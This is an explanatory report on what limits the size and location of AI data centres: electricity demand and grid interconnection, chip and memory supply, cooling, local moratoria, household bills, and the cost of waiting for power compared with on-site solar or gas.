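# Energy, cooling and hardware security as limits on where and how large AI compute is deployed

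## What a large AI data centre needs and what can hold it back

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used data centres for decades to host websites, email and business software. Before the growth of artificial intelligence, even the biggest were manageable customers for an electricity grid, typically under 100 megawatts (MW) according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centres and power grids together. The sites that train and run current AI models can be ten times that size. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to compile its ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). As of November 2026, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is in first place, with computers able to draw about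 1,037 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

National electricity use by data centres has risen along with the size of individual sites. American data centres used about 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's consumption. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures and comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory.

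### From chip to campus

The smallest relevant part of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first designed for drawing images. Nvidia's H100, which analysts still use as a yardstick although newer chips have overtaken it, uses up to 700 watts, about as much as a vacuum cleaner.

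An AI server, also called a node, holds several accelerators, commonly eight. It also contains ordinary processors to coordinate the work, memory, network cards and fans, all of which draw power. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), of which the chips account for 5.6 kW. A server of this sort draws 10 to 20 times as much power as a conventional business server, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which compares the costs of different ways to power AI sites across the United States.

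Servers are mounted in racks, steel cabinets a little under two metres tall. Newer designs connect the GPUs in a rack with links fast enough for them to work as one accelerator. Each rack at Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, holds 72 Nvidia GPUs connected this way (Microsoft, *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, 2025). Power per rack has risen as a result. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kW for a rack in the Fairwater design and 1,360 kW for a row. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, takes 190 to 230 kW per rack, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026).

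Rows of racks fill a hall, a room with controlled temperature and humidity. Outside the hall, transformers lower the grid's voltage, batteries bridge short power interruptions, generators cover longer ones, and chillers, pumps and pipes carry heat away. A campus consists of several buildings of halls. Microsoft's Fairwater campus has three buildings on 315 acres, with 120 miles of underground power cable and hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. Epoch AI expects its computers to need about 2,263 MW when the campus is complete in 2028.

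Builders pack the racks close together because signals take time to travel. Microsoft put the Fairwater racks on two storeys so that they could be stacked as well as placed side by side, which shortens the cables. Even so, the company says the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and it has laid long-distance fibre to connect its campuses.

### Training and inference

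Those chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of accelerators process huge amounts of data for days or months, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers (its weights) until its predictions are good. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests, which creates a quite different pattern of electricity demand.

Power demand during training is nearly steady from hour to hour, with servers running at 70 to 80% of their rated maximum, but it can change sharply within seconds. The accelerators have to pause at intervals to exchange results or save a copy of their progress. Because they all pause together, a site's draw can drop from near full power to 20 or 25% of it and recover just as quickly, as Mughees and colleagues describe. Vercellino and colleagues measured a smaller swing, between roughly 12 and 48 kW, in the combined draw of 16 servers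 with four H100s each while they trained an image generator. At a site with 100,000 chips, a proportional swing would be more than 50 MW. To limit such swings, Microsoft runs filler computations during pauses, lets the GPUs enforce their own power thresholds, and installs energy storage on site.

Demand for inference depends on when people use the models, so it rises during the day and falls at night and at weekends. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes this pattern as smooth, whereas Mughees and colleagues stress its irregular bursts, because nobody knows how much work an answer will take until the model has finished it. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to hours and the second to seconds. An operator can choose when to start a training run but cannot postpone inference, because a user is waiting.

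Inference also leaves more power unused than training does. Earlier measurements in commercial data centres, which Vercellino and colleagues summarise, found that training left about 3% of the power set aside for it unused, and inference about 21%. By sharing that unused power, an operator could run about 30% more inference capacity on the same supply with little slowing. Few large sites do only one kind of work, though. Microsoft designed Fairwater to switch between kinds, and Epoch AI cautions that owners can divide a campus among many users and jobs.

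### How big a supply a site needs

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it uses over time. An H100 server that averages 7.3 kW uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a day. Energy largely determines the electricity bill and is the usual measure in national statistics, but power determines how large the wires, transformers and generators must be. A region can therefore produce a large surplus of energy over a year and still have no line able to carry another 100 MW to a particular site on a hot afternoon.

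The IT load is the power drawn by the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add to it, and this overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, overhead adds 20% to the IT load and takes one sixth of the site's electricity. Operators sometimes state PUE for energy over a whole year and sometimes for power at the peak. The peak figure is normally higher because cooling needs the most power in hot weather.

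A known flaw of PUE is that it counts the electricity used by fans inside servers as computing, because the fans share a meter with the chips. Wasteful fans therefore make a site's ratio look better. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the computer scientist Adam Wierman said PUE had driven large gains in efficiency but that operators can manipulate it.

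Engineers size a site's supply for its design load, the peak power with cooling and a safety margin included. Newkirk and colleagues calculate it for servers running AI training as

design load = number of servers × maximum power per server × PUE in the hottest hours × 1.05

The PUE here is a value that the site exceeds in only 1% of the hours of the year, and the last factor is a 5% allowance for equipment failures. For a site with 100,000 H100 chips the sum runs like this:

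| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100,000 chips ÷ 8 | 12,500 |
| IT load at its peak | 12,500 × 8.5 kW | about 106 MW |
| With cooling and losses | × about 1.17 | about 125 MW |
| Design load | × 1.05 | about 131 MW |

(The 1.17 follows from the 131 MW that Newkirk and colleagues publish for a site of this size, and the exact value depends on the local climate.) A chip that draws 700 watts thus needs about 1,310 watts of supply.

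The result is sensitive to the power assumed per server. At the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW instead of 8.5 kW, the same 100,000 chips would need about 157 MW, enough of an increase to require a bigger substation. Measurements support the lower figure. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rating, and one set of tests cited by Vercellino and colleagues peaked at 8.4 kW. At a lower average draw of 7.3 kW per server, the computers in the example use about 91 MW, or 0.8 terawatt-hours over a year, so a sizeable part of the supply is idle most of the time, though the owner still has to pay for it.

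Figures for a site's size are often published without specifying which of these quantities they refer to. Epoch AI lists the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI at 824 MW of IT power. The trade-press report *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* (Data Center Dynamics) gives 1.2 GW for the same eight buildings because it counts total capacity. The two figures are consistent, since Epoch AI's default peak PUE for operators outside the largest cloud companies is 1.4, and 824 MW times 1.4 is about 1,150 MW.

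### Four ways of being limited

A large AI data centre needs chips, power, cooling, land, permits and a network connection, and a shortage of any of them can hold it back. The binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would let more compute (capacity to do AI arithmetic) run now. If 20,000 chips sit in boxes because the substation is late, power is the binding constraint, and cheaper chips would not add any compute. The other limits only add cost until the binding constraint changes. Limits also differ in kind, and different kinds need different remedies.

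Some limits are physical. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough from racks as dense as Fairwater's, and spending more or waiting longer would not change that. To keep that density, Microsoft had to bring liquid coolant to the chips. The alternative was to spread the same chips over more racks, with longer cables.

Other limits only raise the cost of running a data centre. According to Newkirk and colleagues, a cooling system that relies on cool outdoor conditions can run at a PUE from 1.05 to 1.4, depending on the climate. For the 106 MW of servers in the example, the overhead is about 5 MW in the best case and 42 MW in the worst. The chips do the same work in either climate if the owner can buy the extra power. But if the grid connection has a fixed size, extra cooling leaves less power for servers and so limits compute.

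A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work to supply it takes 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by power engineers at Aalborg University. In the review's table, the whole wait from planning to connection is about 2.5 years in Dallas and 7 in Virginia. Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by generating power on site, and may pay a great deal to do so because idle chips earn nothing.

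Finally, an authority can refuse to allow new data centres. In August 2026 the commissioners of Durham County, North Carolina, voted 4–1 to accept no new large data centres for nine months, according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026), a local radio report. The moratorium exempts buildings under 100,000 square feet that recirculate their cooling water and have no diesel backup. The commissioner who voted against it thought this exemption too generous. Unlike a developer in a grid queue, a developer waiting for the moratorium to end holds no place in line, cannot know what the rules will be in May 2027, and gains nothing by bidding more.

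### What the buildings hold

A large site is also a target for theft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. Model weights may be worth more than the hardware, and they are far easier to carry. Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Meta published that model, but a secret one of the same size would be just as portable. Thieves may also want customers' prompts, documents and code, which a conventional chip must hold in readable form while it works on them. The site's own staff can be a risk, since the company that runs a building often does not own what is inside. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI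 uses them.

Foreign governments have their own reasons to inspect data centres. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know whether the chips it allows abroad stay with the approved buyer, and who uses them, including remotely from a third country. Two rival states that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would each want to check that the other was complying. Satellite images could help. Epoch AI uses visible cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate IT power, and reckons that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But satellite images do not show which model is running or for whom, and an inspector sent inside to find out would be close to the model weights and customer data. Engineers hope to ease that conflict with remote attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of what it is and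 what software it runs. Checking is also hard for local governments, and one Durham commissioner doubted that the county could even verify how much electricity a data centre used.

A developer with the money for 100,000 chips and a data centre designed to draw 131 MW could face different obstacles in Dallas, Virginia, Durham County and a country subject to export restrictions.

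## Electricity supply: is power the binding constraint?

Executives at the largest AI companies often say that electricity limits them. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying so, then argues that the United States has no shortage of energy. Both claims can be true because people use "power shortage" for three different problems. A country can generate too little energy over a year. It can generate enough over the year but have too few power stations to meet demand on the hottest afternoon. Or it can have enough of both but lack a connection at the site and date a developer wants.

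### Three kinds of shortage

Annual energy use is the easiest part of this question to check. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projected 1,000 TWh for 2030 and attributed about three quarters of the growth in use to AI sites, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

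The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency forecasts 33,600 TWh for 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026). Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth. Their share is larger in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that it will reach nearly 12% by 2030, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). That is a lot of new demand for one industry, but a country with five years' notice can generate that much power.

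A popular statistic makes the gap between data centre demand and grid supply sound much wider than it is. The insurance broker Howden calculated that since 2000 the power going to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year, and grid capacity by 2%. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports this as data centre demand growing ten times faster than the system that supplies it. The "ten times" compares growth rates, not amounts of power. Data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth in a year would use about another 1% of the grid's capacity, while 2% growth of the whole grid would add twice as much. If both rates continued, the data centres' share would be about 11% in 2030. Howden also estimates that data centres would have to find up to 58% of their power off the grid by 2030, but only if their share of the grid stayed at 5%, which the broker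 considers unlikely.

Sites built specially for AI are growing fastest. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 of them and infers that their capacity rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. They will reach about 50 GW when complete. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a higher total, about 30 GW at the end of 2025, because it covers AI data centres generally, not only these 93.

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. Their capacity is about 120 GW, according to the IEA figure in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), and utilities have to plan for that larger figure.

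There is better evidence of strain in generating capacity at peak demand. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners offer a price at which they will be available when demand is highest. In the summer of 2026 the auction ended at the maximum allowed price for the third time in a row, and PJM still fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* (2026). The target includes a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so missing it makes an emergency more likely but not certain.

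Part of the shortfall may come from an overestimate of demand. In September PJM's independent market monitor told federal regulators that developers had cancelled or delayed 4,017 MW of the data centre load in PJM's forecast, 42% of the growth PJM had assumed. If the monitor's figure and the auction cover the same period, removing that load would shrink the shortfall but not eliminate it.

The most common obstacle is getting a grid connection where and when it is needed. The IEA's November report found that planned data centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that the grids there can now support. In December 2024, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect about 63 GW of large loads, about three quarters of it for data centres. The total rose to 130 GW four months later and to over 230 GW by January 2026, compared with a record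 peak demand in Texas of 85 GW.

Most of the queued projects may never be built, and the IEA warns against treating a queue as a forecast. But a developer with chips on order still has to get through the queue.

Connection is the first constraint developers meet because of how utilities handle scarcity. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect new customers they cannot serve reliably. When plants or lines are short, existing customers therefore usually keep their power, while new ones wait or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. A long wait can thus result from a shortage of power stations as well as a shortage of lines.

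### How a large site joins the grid

Interconnection is the study, approval and building work needed to connect a large load or a power plant to the grid. For a data centre, it starts with a request to the local utility that states the site, date and peak power. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100 chips, the request would be for about 131 MW.

Engineers at the utility or regional grid operator add the new load to a computer model of the network and examine the hardest hours of the year. A grid has to keep working after it loses any single line or transformer, so they remove these one at a time and look for overloads. Suppose the nearest substation has two transformers of 200 MW each and already serves 120 MW. Together they could easily carry the new total of 251 MW, but if one were out of service, the other would be overloaded. The substation therefore needs a third transformer before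 the data centre can connect, even though it was using only 30% of its capacity.

The engineers also check whether the voltage would stay steady and whether circuit breakers could interrupt the current in a short circuit. For AI sites, they also have to check what happens when demand falls and recovers by tens of megawatts within seconds, as it can during training.

The study lists the upgrades, with a cost and a date. The developer and the utility then agree who pays for what and sign a contract, and many utilities now want collateral at this point. Equipment orders, land, permits, construction and tests follow. The utility often supplies power in stages, with part of it arriving a year or more before the rest.

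Many grid operators handle connection requests first come, first served, which Gillett complains can leave a valuable project queued behind a less important one. Each connection study relies on assumptions about the projects ahead in the queue, so when one of them withdraws, the expected power flows change and engineers may have to repeat their work. New power plants go through similar studies, often by the same staff, and their median wait has also grown, from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. A data centre in a region that needs another power plant may therefore depend on both queues.

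Equipment takes years as well. The table sets the IEA's lead times beside the time it takes to put up a data centre.

| What a developer waits for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre building | 1.5 to 3 years |
| A large transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| A gas turbine | about 5 years |
| A grid connection, in many places | up to 5 to 10 years |

A transformer ordered on the day construction starts may arrive about when the building is ready, but it will arrive later if the developer must wait for the result of a study before ordering. New transmission lines take even longer because they cross many people's land, and each owner or authority along the route may object. Epoch AI, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), mentions American lines that need approval from 1,700 landowners.

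Utilities are also out of practice at expanding. According to Gramlich, they built heavily in the 1980s and 1990s, ended up with spare capacity, and then had roughly 25 years of little growth in demand. Demand is now growing again, and he attributes about half of the growth to data centres and half to electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories.

Regulators and operators are trying to shorten the queues. Some demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, and connect the most ready projects first. Others give priority to sites that avoid congested parts of the network, or set deadlines for their own studies. These changes remove weak requests fairly quickly but don't shorten transformer delivery times.

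### Has electricity replaced chips as the limit?

The claim that electricity, not chips, now limits AI needs four things to be true:

1. Companies own chips that they cannot switch on.
2. What those chips lack is electricity.
3. Factories could supply more chips than sites can power.
4. Money cannot solve the power problem soon enough to matter.

There is direct evidence that some AI chips have sat idle for lack of power. Business Insider reported in October 2026, citing internal emails, that Amazon was buying Nvidia systems although some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run them. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion of racks in August and around $3 billion every month after that, and that some went into warehouses until the power infrastructure was ready. At about $30 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, the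 August delivery would need roughly 170 MW and each later month's about 100 MW. Only some of these racks were stored, so the idle stock was probably small compared with the tens of gigawatts in use worldwide.

Amazon has the racks so early because, under its Early Rack Receipt programme, it takes ownership of them earlier in the supply chain to secure scarce Nvidia hardware. If it could buy chips whenever its substations were ready, it would have little reason to pay for them months ahead and store them. The warehoused racks are therefore evidence of both a power problem at particular sites and a chip shortage in the market.

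"Dark GPUs", the industry's name for chips that owners have bought but cannot use, can be idle because of an unfinished building or a badly designed system as well as a lack of power. "Power infrastructure" may also mean a transformer or switchgear on the site, and doubling the number of power stations in the region would not help a rack that is waiting for a transformer. The Amazon case therefore supports the claim that power delivery holds back some chips, but it provides little evidence about whether the country generates enough electricity.

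The weakest part of the claim is the assumption that factories could supply more chips than sites can power. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor, and making a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. In November, the IEA also still listed advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory, as a bottleneck.

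Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and the IEA's own projection is close to that rate. The agency bases its projection on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so its 950 TWh for 2030 already reflects the supply of chips, with grid delays as a further limit. It expects both constraints to ease after 2030, which is why its faster scenario has moved closer to the central one in the near term but diverges from it later.

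Singh reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley put the net power shortfall facing American data centre developers at 34%, or 32 GW, through 2028, which implies that they want about 94 GW in total. If memory makers can equip only about 25 GW of servers a year worldwide, some of that 94 GW may be for machines that nobody can build by 2028. How much depends on the bank's starting year and on how much overhead it includes, so the memory limit is a reason to discount the estimate but not to dismiss it.

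Long connection queues are weak evidence that power is the binding constraint. By August 2026 developers had requested 1,066 GW of connections for American data centres, about 83% of the generating capacity of all the country's large power stations. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which compiled the total, expects utilities to commit to serving only about 28% of it, TechRadar reports. Many developers file the same project with several utilities and go with whichever answers first. Others are speculators who hope to sell land with a place in the queue attached. Even the 28% comes to about 300 GW, two and a half times the data-centre capacity the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030, so some of those projects may also shrink or slip into the next decade.

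Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require contracts that commit customers to provide credit, guarantee revenue and make up any shortfall in payments. The data centre load that it rated highly probable then fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and projects under study fell from about 43 GW to 25 GW. Some of the lost load may have come from real projects whose developers went to utilities with easier terms, but developers who badly needed Exelon's power would presumably have signed.

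Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that money could mostly solve the power problem in time, and that power would add months, not years, to construction. It reasoned that the chips in a leading data centre cost roughly ten times as much as the power, so an owner would rather pay triple for electricity than leave the chips idle. Real electricity prices in the United States had also been flat for about twenty years, which suggests to Epoch AI that the country built few power plants because demand grew little, not because it had lost the ability to build them.

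Epoch AI then assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030, more than the 30 to 80 GW it considers likely, and looks for ways to supply it. Two big turbine makers alone plan to produce more than 200 GW by then. Solar could add about 40 GW after allowing for nights and cloud, and data centres could use tens of gigawatts of existing capacity if they agreed to cut back during the few hours when the grid is most strained.

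The turbine figure needs the closest scrutiny because it is a worldwide total. American customers provided 20 to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue, which would suggest 40 to 80 GW for the United States. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at the peak, which lowers the range to 32 to 64 GW, and data centres would share that with every other buyer. Epoch AI accepts that many turbines are going elsewhere and expects AI companies to outbid other customers. They may well do so, but that would shift the shortage to other buyers, and it would not cut a five-year wait for a turbine to two years. Epoch AI also admits that cutting back power use at peak hours is untested at anything near this scale.

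Events since then fall between the two extremes. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 and still had racks in storage, so a large budget did not prevent delays everywhere. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of American data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for. Yet the capacity of the 93 AI sites grew tenfold in two years, which is hard to reconcile with a general standstill.

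People disagree about whether power is the binding constraint partly because they have different dates in mind. Epoch AI asks whether the United States can power its AI chips in 2030, whereas the binding constraint is the one whose removal would let more compute run now. A late substation can hold up a campus in 2026 but make little difference to total US compute in 2030, provided that the chips can go to another site in the meantime. The answer also differs between countries. Epoch AI's essay replies to the argument that China will win the AI race by default because it builds power stations faster. China still lacks chips in both quantity and quality, so more electricity would not give it much more compute.

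Financing and local opposition could also replace power and chips as the main limit. An AI data centre with its computers costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station of the same capacity, and the IEA's projection implies $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The large technology companies used to pay for such projects out of the cash they earned. Their spending in 2026 will absorb almost all of that cash, so they are borrowing, and lenders can change their minds quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing lost nearly all the stock market value they had gained in the previous six months. Local opposition stopped or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

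On this evidence, a grid connection is often the binding constraint for a developer who already has chips and financing and wants a large American site within two years. Worldwide, memory and packaging also limit the number of AI servers, so suddenly doubling grid capacity would not double that number. If memory prices fell sharply while connection times stayed the same, that would be a sign that power had become the limit for the industry as a whole.

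### Household bills

Much of the local opposition to data centres is about the price of electricity. Whether they raise it depends mainly on how a utility recovers its fixed costs, which do not change with each kilowatt-hour. For example, a utility that spends $500 million a year on lines and substations and sells 10 TWh has to charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre that buys another 1 TWh and needs no new equipment lowers the charge to about 4.5 cents for everybody. If serving the data centre takes an extra $100 million a year of new equipment, and the utility spreads that over all customers, the charge rises to about 5.5 cents. The charge would stay at 5 cents if the new equipment cost $50 million a year.

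According to the IEA, steady new demand can lower electricity prices where a region has spare supply and raise them where supply is tight. The agency's November report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says its analysis "does not yet show a clear relationship" between the growth of data centre capacity and price increases.

In a *Nature Energy* study, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated how much data centres raised wholesale electricity prices, which utilities and retailers pay to generators, in 2025. Arshad reports their estimates as nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so southern Bay Area bills would have been about 6 to 10% higher if suppliers had passed on the whole increase. The study also found that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs their growth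 caused across four grids, or $3.12 billion out of $8.25 billion, and that the burden was heaviest on poorer and rural households.

These findings are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The IEA looked for a general relationship between data centre growth and prices, and such a comparison can miss local effects because gas prices, storms and old equipment also move bills. Feng and You estimated how much data centres added to prices in particular places, where the effect should be largest. Their estimate depends on a model of what prices would otherwise have been, and changes in wholesale prices reach households late and only in part. The finding about infrastructure costs is harder to explain away, because it concerns who pays, and some customers can subsidise others even if average prices do not rise.

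If a speculative request leads a utility to build a substation for a data centre that never opens, the remaining customers pay for it. Exelon kept its $41 billion investment plan through 2029 unchanged after its probable data centre load fell by nearly 40%, though utilities also invest for many other reasons. Utilities are now requiring large customers to commit for longer, and the average minimum contract has risen from 4.6 years before 2024 to about 10.8 years. That is still shorter than the decades over which a utility usually recovers the cost of a power line.

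Virginia has moved to stop utilities from charging ordinary customers for data centres' costs. Voters elsewhere have gone further, rejecting data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across the United States on 3 November 2026.

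## Speed to power: on-site generation, flexible load and the cost of waiting

The industry calls the time from the decision to build until the chips can run "speed to power". A developer facing a long wait for grid power can start sooner by generating power on site or by accepting a connection that the grid operator may interrupt when supplies are tight. On-site power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much waiting would cost.

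### The price of a year's wait

Energy economists compare power sources by their levelized cost of energy (LCOE), the average price per kilowatt-hour that would exactly repay what a plant costs over its life. To find it, they add up the yearly costs of building and running the plant, add up the energy it delivers, and divide. Later years count for less in both sums, because money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. With Cₜ for the cost in year t, Eₜ for the energy delivered and r for the yearly discount rate, the formula is

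LCOE = Σ(Cₜ × dₜ) ÷ Σ(Eₜ × dₜ), where dₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^(t + ½)

The half in the exponent treats each year's costs and energy as falling in the middle of the year.

LCOE leaves out what the data centre loses while it waits for the plant. Newkirk and colleagues add that loss as an extra cost, Vₜ:

Vₜ = Hₜ × N × p

speed-adjusted LCOE = Σ((Cₜ + Vₜ) × dₜ) ÷ Σ(Eₜ × dₜ)

Here Hₜ is the number of hours in year t that the chips are idle, N is the number of chips, and p is the price of renting one chip for an hour. The paper sets p at $2.40, an index price for the H100. It treats the rental price as the minimum value of an hour, because an owner who cannot earn that much from a chip should rent it to somebody who can.

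For 100,000 chips, a year's wait costs 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion. Including cooling, the site would use roughly 0.9 TWh a year, which costs about $90 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A year of delay costs more than twenty times as much as a year of electricity. The table shows what the formula adds to the price of each kilowatt-hour at this site, using the study's 7% discount rate and 27-year horizon.

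| Years until power arrives | Cost of waiting, per kWh |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.41 |
| 3 | $0.65 |
| 4 | $0.92 |
| 5 | $1.21 |

Each extra year adds 24 to 29 cents. Industrial customers in Houston pay about 5.5 cents for the power itself.

### Solar in 85% of locations

Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power the 131 MW example site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One solar system distributes alternating current (AC), as the grid does. The other uses direct current (DC) throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so this system avoids converting to AC and back, which saves equipment and energy and makes it about 18% cheaper on average than the AC one. The off-grid systems had to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

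The options differ most in how long they take. The study's assumed timelines are two years for solar and batteries, about four for gas because of the wait for turbines, and two and a half to five for a grid connection, depending on the region.

If delay costs nothing, grid power is generally cheapest. When the cost of idle chips is included, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If gas plants could be ready in three years, solar would still be cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

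In West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 68 cents once a two-year wait is included. Grid power at the Houston price would cost nearly the same after a three-year wait, about 71 cents, but about $1.27 after five years. In East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes about three years, the study finds grid power cheaper with the wait included.

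The cost of solar power depends less on annual sunshine than on the longest run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through it. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight in a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the first and 61 cents at the second.

The 85% is a share of locations, not of likely projects, many of which need to be near users, fibre or an existing campus.

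### Does the result survive its assumptions?

The formula assumes the owner bought the chips before construction began. That is sometimes true, as with the racks Amazon put in storage, but a developer who can delay the purchase until power is near keeps the money in the meantime. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, the 100,000 chips would cost about $3.2 billion, or 73 cents per chip-hour over a five-year life. Postponing the purchase would cut the loss from $2.40 to about $1.67 an hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate the chip value at which solar and the grid would cost the same, and the median across locations is $1.61 an hour. By this rough estimate, solar would cost less than the grid in only a little over half of locations. A company that could put its chips in somebody else's data centre would lose even less.

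The rental price also stays at $2.40 however long the wait, although an H100 left unused for five years would be worth far less. Newkirk and colleagues expect the value of speed to rise because newer chips do more work per hour. That reasoning applies to an owner who buys new chips when the power arrives, but such an owner has not paid for chips that sit idle.

The study estimates grid waits from the median time that power plants took to connect between 2018 and 2023, because comparable records for large customers are lacking. This could overstate or understate the waits for data centres, but the seven years that Song and colleagues give for data centres in Virginia is longer than any wait the study assumes. The study also leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which makes grid power look cheaper than it is.

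Land could be a bigger obstacle than the model suggests. A site with an average draw of 100 MW needs about 400 MW of panels if they produce a quarter of their rated output over the year, not counting extra panels for cloudy weeks. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, that is nearly 1,700 acres, more than five times the area of Microsoft's Fairwater campus. A site that draws a gigawatt on average would need about 26 square miles. Newkirk and colleagues find that the price of land hardly changes their results, but they assume that developers can obtain it without delay. A year lost to a zoning dispute would add about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour and could eliminate solar's advantage.

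The DC design also needs some safety equipment that is not yet on the market, and few electricians have worked on DC systems of this size.

I put the most weight on the size of the delay cost, because it remains large even at half the rental price, and the least on the ranking of technologies.

### What developers are building

In the study, each developer must choose one permanent power supply, but many developers plan to use one supply while they wait for another. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes such a plan. In the first 24 months, the developer installs gas turbines or engines with large batteries, and the data centre starts running without a grid connection. The main transformer is in place by month 36. The grid connection arrives between months 48 and 60, and the developer keeps a few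 of the generators as backup.

On-site generation depends on getting generators quickly. Large turbines take years to arrive, but developers can rent turbines or buy smaller engines sooner. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, which reports on the IEA's work.

The IEA counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Across all kinds of on-site power, developers have proposed 70 GW but are building only 5.6 GW, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings by the newsletter currentclimatedp.

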